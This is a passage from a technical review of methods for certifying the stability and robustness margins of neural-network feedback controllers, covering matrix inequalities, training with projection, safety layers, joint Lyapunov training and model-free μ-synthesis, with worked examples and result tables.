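This doesn't always mean the trajectories converge to a point. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a constant bias b and a plant error that alternates between two values. Each step multiplies the state by 0.7 or 0.6, in turn, and then adds b. For b = 1, every trajectory ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93. But if one trajectory converges to a point, all of them converge to the same point.

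### Programs that grow with the network

The full matrix inequality has at least one row per neuron. Wang and colleagues tested it on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, using networks with 50 neurons per layer. The program ran with 60 layers, or 3,000 neurons, but ran out of memory with 80.

A test based on the small-gain theorem takes much less computation. It summarises the whole network by its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can amplify the difference between two inputs. The matrix inequality then no longer grows with depth, but the test ignores how the network and the plant interact.

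Wang and colleagues propose a compromise in which a Lipschitz estimator first chooses multipliers for every layer of the network but the last. A smaller inequality then links the plant to the last two layers, and its size does not depend on how many layers come before them. If this step fails, the algorithm adjusts the weighting of the network's inputs and tries again, for up to ten rounds. It returns either "certified" or "unknown".

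The table shows the smallest gain from disturbance to error that each method could certify for a plant with five states and unmodelled dynamics. Lower values are tighter bounds.

| Method | 20 layers | 60 layers | 100 layers | 5,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inequality | 7.76 | 7.68 | out of memory | out of memory |
| Reduced, accurate estimator | 7.91 | 7.75 | 7.98 | out of memory |
| Reduced, fast estimator | 8.85 | 8.54 | 8.75 | 7.72 |
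| Small gain, accurate estimator | 9.82 | 9.20 | 9.72 | out of memory |
| Small gain, fast estimator | 10.74 | 10.73 | 11.40 | 10.29 |

The reduced method gives results within about 2 per cent of those from the full inequality where both can run, and with the fast estimator it handles 250,000 neurons. Wang and colleagues report that it takes about as long as the small-gain test. Another estimator, which solves a small semidefinite program for each layer, did not finish within an hour on a network with 5,000 layers.

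They also analysed a spacecraft docking controller with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, allowing for independent errors of up to 5 per cent in the two thrusters. They certified a gain of 1.15 with the full inequality, 1.23 with the reduced method and 1.79 with the small-gain test.

These are easier problems than stabilising an unstable plant with a network alone. The five-state plant is stable without the network, and in the docking example a linear-quadratic regulator stabilises the spacecraft while the network adds a correction. This is why the global slope bounds are sufficient. The reduced method removes much of the memory problem, but the sector still cannot rule out a network that does nothing.

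### Sampling

Neural controllers run on digital computers, which sample the output and hold the control signal constant until the next update. A continuous-time certificate may not survive this. Near y = 0 the one-neuron network acts as a gain of 6, so with a sampling period of h seconds each step multiplies y by

e^h − 6(e^h − 1).

This factor drops below −1 when h exceeds about 0.34 s, and the loop then oscillates with growing amplitude. If the computer also takes a full period to evaluate the network, the limit on h falls to about 0.15 s.

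The remedy is to write the inequality for the sampled plant, replacing the derivative of xᵀXx with its change per step. Yin and colleagues do this with a sampling period of 0.02 s. Ma and colleagues extend the analysis to a sensor that sends a new state only when a triggering rule requires it. They use one program to choose both the rule's parameters and the region of attraction, because less frequent updates can shrink the region.

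### Contact and cameras

All these methods start from a nominal linear model and a bound on everything that model leaves out. A simulator of a walking robot may provide neither. When a foot lands on rigid ground, its velocity changes almost instantly. Two nearly identical states can also lead to very different ones a moment later, if the foot just clears the edge of a step from one state and just catches it from the other. The ratio of the later difference to the earlier one has no upper limit, so the contact has no finite incremental gain.

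One could model the ground as a stiff spring that only pushes, so that its force is a ReLU function of how far the foot has sunk in. This function satisfies a sector bound, but the sector also contains every weaker spring, down to zero stiffness. For a 10 kg leg on ground with a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, that range runs from no spring at all to one that makes the leg bounce at 100 rad/s. The controller would have to be stable with all of these springs, including ones whose stiffness can change at any moment.

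Camera inputs cause a different problem, because the inequality requires a formula for how the network's input depends on the plant's state. In the examples above, the input is the state itself or a linear measurement of it, but an image also depends on lighting, backgrounds and dirt on the lens.

An engineer can separate the vision system from the controller and bound the error in the vision system's position estimate. In the running example with K = 3, if the estimate is always within ε of the true y, the output stays within 1.5ε of zero in the long run. The bound ε is then part of the uncertainty set, and the engineer has to support it with test images. If those images don't include a low sun, the proof doesn't cover that condition.

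### Proofs about the nominal model

Much of the work on neural network verification is about bounding a network's outputs over a set of possible inputs, rather than proving a margin. Combined with a plant model, a verifier can also show that the loop avoids certain states for a given number of steps. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work that uses quadratic constraints for both the output bounds and the closed-loop analysis.

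Such a proof can be correct and still guarantee little robustness. For the nominal plant dy/dt = y + u, a steeper controller returns the output to zero faster, so a network that acts like a gain of 100 would easily pass verification. But a delay of 16 milliseconds destabilises that loop, while the limit with a gain of 3 was 435 milliseconds.

A verifier can include uncertain parameters and bounded disturbances by enlarging the set it propagates. Unmodelled dynamics are harder to include because the engineer would have to choose the hidden states in advance, as in a robust Markov decision process. An integral quadratic constraint does not require this choice.

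This difference matters for the stability margins that aviation regulators ask for, because proving that the nominal aircraft stays within its flight envelope does not show that it has a 6 dB margin. The one-neuron network shows how such a requirement might apply to a nonlinear controller. Linearised at y = 0, it tolerates a gain reduction of 15.6 dB. Over all states, the certified limit is only 3.5 dB. It would meet a 6 dB requirement at its operating point but fail it for large displacements, because with half the modelled gain (a reduction of about 6 dB) the output escapes once it exceeds 9.

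## Training controllers that carry a certificate

If the matrix inequality has no solution for a trained network, the engineer has no proof that the guarantee holds for that controller. The simplest remedy is to train again. Calafiore and El Ghaoui train a network in simulation, then fix its weights and try to solve the inequality. They accept the network only if a solution exists. Otherwise, they resume training with a penalty on the amount by which the inequality fails. Any network that passes has a valid guarantee, however it was trained, but the procedure may never produce one. Other methods enforce the guarantee during training.

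### Projecting after each training step

Junnarkar and colleagues choose the required disk margin in advance, then alternate between two steps. The first uses reinforcement learning to change the weights to improve the reward. The second checks whether the new weights still satisfy the inequality for that margin and, if they don't, replaces them with nearby weights that do.

For a constant gain K in the running example, the symmetric disk margin is 2(K − 1)/(K + 1). Requiring α ≥ 0.353 therefore means K ≥ 1.43. If a training step lowers K to 1.2, the projection raises it to 1.43.

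Projecting a network is harder because the inequality contains products of the controller's parameters and the certificate X. Even with a single gain, dy/dt = (1 − K)y gives the condition 2X(1 − K) < 0, which contains the product XK. Substituting N = XK gives 2X − 2N < 0, which is linear in X and N, and K = N/X recovers the gain. A similar but longer substitution works for the network if the multiplier for the plant error stays fixed during the projection. The algorithm first finds a certificate for some controller near the new weights. It then keeps that certificate and finds the weights closest to the new ones that the certificate covers.

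The test plant is a simulated cart carrying a 1 m flexible rod, and a sensor measures the position of the rod's tip. The certified network has two internal states and 16 tanh neurons. The required margin of α = 0.353 guarantees 3 dB of gain or 20 degrees of phase, about half the usual requirements. The reward for a two-second run is at most 4,000.

| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Approximate reward (mean of three runs) |
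|---|---|---|
| Two unconstrained networks | none | 3,000 each |
| Certified network | 0.353 | 2,250 |
| Certified linear controller | 0.353 | 1,500 |

The certified network recovers about half of the reward that the linear controller gives up, although three runs are few.

The margin is proved for a rigid model with two states, but the training rewards come from a flexible model with four. If the rod is as stiff as steel, the other published parameters put the flexible model outside the certified disk above about 128 rad/s. (The paper prints Young's modulus as 200 × 10⁻⁹ GPa instead of 200 GPa. With the printed value, the limit would be about 2.7 rad/s.) The certificate therefore doesn't prove that the network stabilises the flexible rod it trained on. It also leaves out the simulation's 20 N force limit.

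Within its model, however, the method gives a true stability margin, which covers unmodelled dynamics.

### What a network can do that a linear controller cannot

The plant for which Calafiore and El Ghaoui prove that a neural controller outperforms every linear one is

x_(t+1) = 1.5x_t + u_t, with |u_t| ≤ 1,

where x₀ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 and the cost is the discounted sum of x². Even a linear controller with memory must start with an action of the form u₀ = d + kx₀. To respect the limit for every starting state, it needs |d| + |k| ≤ 1. The best choice is u₀ = −x₀, which leaves x₁ = 0.5x₀, with a mean square of 1/12.

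A network with two ReLU neurons can compute u = −1.5x and clip the result at ±1. It brings every state within 2/3 of zero to exactly zero in one step, and all the others in two. The mean square of x₁ is then 1/36, and the total costs are

- network: 1/3 + β/36
- any linear controller: at least 1/3 + β/12

For β = 0.95, the network's cost is at least 13 per cent lower. The result still holds with a small penalty on control effort.

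The comparison depends on what counts as a linear controller. Clipping the linear law u = −1.5x gives the same controller as the network. Calafiore and El Ghaoui also point out that no network can beat the best nonlinear feedback law, since a network is itself such a law.

They leave robustness margins for future work, but the gain margins are easy to calculate here. From any starting state strictly between −1 and 1, the network tolerates gain factors from 1/2 to 5/3, while the linear controller u = −x tolerates factors from 1/2 to 5/2. The network has a lower cost but a smaller upper gain margin, 4.4 dB instead of 8 dB.

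### Networks that are stable for any weights

Another approach restricts the controller's structure so that every choice of weights stabilises the plant, which means training needs no projection. Youla-REN (2022), a method by Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester, does this by building on the Youla parameterisation, which describes all stabilising linear controllers in terms of one free stable system.

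In the running example, let u = −3y + v, where v comes from the network. If the network received y directly, it could learn v = 3y, which cancels the stabilising feedback. Instead, the controller runs a model of the stabilised plant,

dŷ/dt = −2ŷ + v,

and gives the network only the prediction error e = y − ŷ. With an exact model and a disturbance d, subtracting the two equations gives

de/dt = −2e + d.

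The network's input does not depend on its output v, so any stable network, however nonlinear, leaves the loop stable.

If the model is wrong, v does affect e, and the guarantee then depends on the network's gain. Suppose that the actuator delivers u + Δu and that the network has an energy gain of at most q. The gain from Δ's output back to its input is then at most 1.5 + q/2, so by the small-gain theorem the loop is stable whenever

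‖Δ‖∞ < 2/(3 + q).

The limit is the familiar 2/3 when q = 0, 1/2 when q = 1, and 1/4 when q = 5. Youla-REN lets the engineer fix a bound on the recurrent network's gain that holds for all weights. Such a design can keep a margin against unmodelled dynamics, but the engineer must first have a linear controller that stabilises the plant. A more active network also leaves less margin.

### A safety layer at the output

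In *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies* (2020), Donti, Roderick and colleagues leave the network unrestricted but correct its output. They first use robust control to find a linear controller and a Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx that falls for every allowed disturbance. At each state, they compute the set of actions that make V fall fast enough even under the worst disturbance. A final layer replaces the network's proposed action with the nearest action in this set. The set is never empty because it always contains the linear controller's action.

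In the running example with a pole between 0 and 2, we can write dy/dt = y + u + w with |w| ≤ |y|. Take V = y² and require dV/dt ≤ −V. In the worst case w = y, so the condition becomes

yu ≤ −2.5y².

At y = 1, the action must be −2.5 or lower. The layer changes a network output of −1 to −2.5 but leaves an output of −4 unchanged. The layer is differentiable almost everywhere, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the network through it.

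Donti and colleagues tested this on five simulated plants. The table gives each controller's average quadratic cost under normal conditions, then its cost under a disturbance chosen to do it the most damage. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Plant | PPO alone | Robust linear controller | PPO with the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, disturbance bound independent of u | 21 / unstable | 253 / 1,009 | 33 / 2,321 |
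| Synthetic, disturbance bound dependent on u | 82 / unstable | 199 / 1,900 | 80 / 1,669 |
| Cart-pole | 7.2 / 172 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Planar quadrotor | 7.7 / 138 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
| Microgrid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

The layer kept every plant stable and always had a lower cost than the robust linear controller under normal conditions. But it guarantees only stability, not a low cost, and in the microgrid its worst-case cost was nine times that of the linear controller.

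The guarantee is also weaker than a stability margin because it covers only disturbances that stay within the bound at every instant. With |w| ≤ |y|, the disturbance must be zero whenever y is zero, and an earlier section showed that an actuator lag violates this condition. The layer also doesn't stop the network from reacting too strongly. In the example, it would allow u = −100y, the steep controller from the previous section that tolerates very little delay.

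### Training the controller and its proof together

The layer relies on a Lyapunov function fixed before training. A different function might prove stability over a larger region. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) therefore trains the controller and the function together. The function is a quadratic xᵀPx multiplied by a factor that a second neural network computes.

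Training penalises violations of the Lyapunov conditions at random states. Random samples can miss thin areas where the conditions fail, so the algorithm also searches for the worst violations by gradient descent and trains on those. When it finds no more violations for a while, it enlarges the region.

Training does not guarantee that the required inequality holds, so a program called α,β-CROWN checks it afterwards. The program divides the region into boxes and computes a lower bound on the inequality's margin in each. If every bound is positive, the inequality holds throughout the region. Unlike the sector method, this check uses the actual formulas for the network, the pendulum's sine term and the motor limit. Only the unknown part of the plant needs a quadratic bound.

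The test plant is a 0.15 kg pendulum whose motor can deliver only 2 per cent more torque than it takes to hold the pendulum horizontal. The controller has two internal states and eight ReLU neurons. The first test certifies that the gain from a torque disturbance to the state is at most 100. The second certifies stability when the delivered torque may differ from the commanded torque by up to 25 per cent. The table shows the area of the certified region, in units of angle times angular velocity.

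| Method | Disturbance gain | 25% input error |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequality | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| Training the Lyapunov function only | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Training both | 12.5 | 8.1 |

The final regions are 78 times as large as those from the matrix inequality in the first test and 10 times as large in the second. Most of the improvement came from the better verifier, which enlarged the first region 51-fold before any training. Joint training then enlarged the regions by another 52 per cent in the first test and 35 per cent in the second. Solving the matrix inequality took about two seconds, but joint training and verification took 32 minutes for the first test and 115 minutes for the second on a high-end graphics card.

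The certified range of input gains, 0.75 to 1.25, is about 2 dB in each direction. The proof doesn't cover phase shifts, because it requires the torque error to stay within 25 per cent of the command at every instant. An actuator lag violates this when the command passes through zero. Junnarkar and colleagues plan to extend the method to integral quadratic constraints, which can describe such dynamics. Their verification also leaves out a ball of radius about 0.03 around the equilibrium, because the program can prove only strict inequalities.

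### Searching for the best H-infinity controller

Policy search can also minimise the H-infinity norm itself. The existing convergence proofs concern linear controllers.

The norm is a difficult objective because its peak can jump from one frequency to another. For additive errors in the running example with a constant gain K,

‖KS‖∞ = max(K, K/(K − 1)).

The first term is the gain at high frequency and the second is the gain at ω = 0. They are equal at the best value of K, K = 2, where the slope jumps from −1 to +1. Gradient descent with a fixed step would keep crossing this point, and the gradient would never become small enough to show that the search is close.

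Researchers therefore use a broader definition of a stationary point. At a Clarke stationary point, some weighted average of the nearby slopes, taken in the limit, is zero. K = 2 qualifies because the slopes on either side, −1 and +1, average to zero. No algorithm can find such points in finite time for nonsmooth functions in general, so practical methods look for a Goldstein stationary point, which is defined using the average of slopes within a small radius. In the example, K = 2.05 qualifies with a radius of 0.1 because there are slopes of both signs within that radius.

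A stationary point could still be a poor local optimum. According to *Algorithmic Optimality Guarantees for Nonsmooth H∞ Output-Feedback Policy Search* (Soleymani and Jaillet, 2026), Guo and Hu ruled this out when the controller measures the full state. Tang and Zheng then extended the result to controllers that estimate the state, if the closed loop has a certificate with certain non-degeneracy properties. Both results concern exact stationary points, which an algorithm only approaches.

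Soleymani and Jaillet prove a version for approximate ones. Although the norm isn't convex in the controller's parameters, a change of variables turns the set of controllers and certificates into a convex set. Take any controller K and an optimal one K*, both with suitable certificates. Along the straight line between them in the new variables, the certified bound falls steadily from J(K) to J(K*), where J is the H-infinity norm. The true norm can't exceed this bound, so it must initially fall at least as fast. If v is the initial direction of this path in the controller's parameters and ε is the size of the smallest generalised gradient at K, the norm can't fall faster than ε‖v‖. This gives

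J(K) − J(K*) ≤ ε‖v‖.

Within a bounded set of such controllers, a nearly stationary controller is therefore nearly optimal. The constant relating the two depends on the plant and the certificates, so an engineer can't determine it from the data. Recent work also gives convergence rates for discrete-time robust control, but its stronger condition for reaching the optimum applies only when the full state is measured.

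Riccati equations and matrix inequalities already solve the H-infinity synthesis problem when the model is known. The new results on controller search matter mainly when the search uses data instead of a model. Such a search only estimates the final closed-loop H-infinity norm, but the small-gain test needs an upper bound on it.

### Mu-synthesis without a model

*Model-Free μ Synthesis via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Keivan, Havens and colleagues, 2021) replaces both halves of D-K iteration with experiments on a simulator. With the scalings D fixed, the algorithm trains a controller against an adversary that chooses the disturbance, as in the H-infinity game. With the controller fixed, it changes each scaling slightly in both directions, then moves it in the direction that lowers the estimated norm. The simulator must let the algorithm read the signal that Δ would receive and inject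 the signal that Δ would return.

The test plant has two masses joined by a spring, with errors of up to 25 per cent in each of its two inputs. The controller is a constant matrix that multiplies the measured state. After five rounds, the upper bound on μ was within 2 per cent of the value from model-based D-K iteration. The search took about 2,500 controller updates and 25 minutes on a laptop. Because D is constant, the bound also applies to errors that vary with time.

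Keivan and colleagues give no proof of convergence. They estimate the H-infinity norm by repeatedly passing a signal through the simulator and reversing it in time, which turns it into the signal that the loop amplifies most. A finite run usually underestimates the norm. For T = 3/(s + 2) in the running example, the largest gain is 0.99 over a run of 1 s and 1.44 over 5 s, whereas the true norm is 1.5. An engineer who relied on the 1 s run would conclude that the loop tolerates relative errors of 101 per cent, when the limit is 67 per cent. To prove how much error the final controller tolerates, the engineer would still need a model to test it.

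### Guarantees with a stated probability

For machines with cameras or hard contacts, none of these proofs may be available. Weaker guarantees can still be useful there.

In Lyapunov-guided learning, an algorithm learns a candidate Lyapunov function along with the policy and penalises states where the function does not decrease. Donti and colleagues cite work that does this for H-infinity problems. This resembles joint training without the final verification, so the conditions may fail between the sampled states. The gap between testing and proof can be small. In the pendulum experiment's disturbance-gain test, the search found no counterexamples in a region of 13.1, and α,β-CROWN proved the conditions for 12.5. But that problem has only four state variables, including the controller's, and a search is more likely to miss a violation when there are many more.

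Statistical guarantees don't need a Lyapunov function. The simplest conformal method uses the counting argument applied earlier to hard disk drives. If the engineer tests a fixed controller on 99 random plants, the probability that the next random plant's largest output exceeds all those recorded is at most 1 per cent. This holds for any controller and any simulator. The probability of stability in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, mentioned earlier, is also a statistical guarantee.

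Like the random tests discussed earlier, such a guarantee depends on the assumed distribution of plants and can miss a slow instability. Unlike a margin, it also allows some plants to fail. Suppose the gain factor in the running example is uniformly distributed between 0.3 and 1.7. The loop is unstable below 1/3, so 2.4 per cent of machines would be unstable every time they ran, yet a random sample of 99 plants has a 9 per cent chance of including none of them.

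### Size of the certified systems

The certified examples are still small. The table lists the largest plant for each method that was tested with a neural network.

| Method | Plant in the proof | Controller | Errors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection after each step | Rigid cart, 2 states | 2 states, 16 neurons | Disk margin of 0.353, including unmodelled dynamics |
| Safety layer | Planar quadrotor, 6 states | Network of any size plus the layer | Disturbances bounded at each instant |
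| Joint training | Pendulum, 2 states | 2 states, 8 neurons | 25% input error at each instant |

The safety layer can handle a network of any size because its proof does not depend on the network's internals. Verification after training has also worked on much larger networks. For example, Wang and colleagues verified one with 250,000 neurons, though the plant was small and already stable.

All the experiments in this section were simulations. Turchetta and colleagues did use a real pendulum to test controllers trained for robustness, but they measured the margins and did not prove them.
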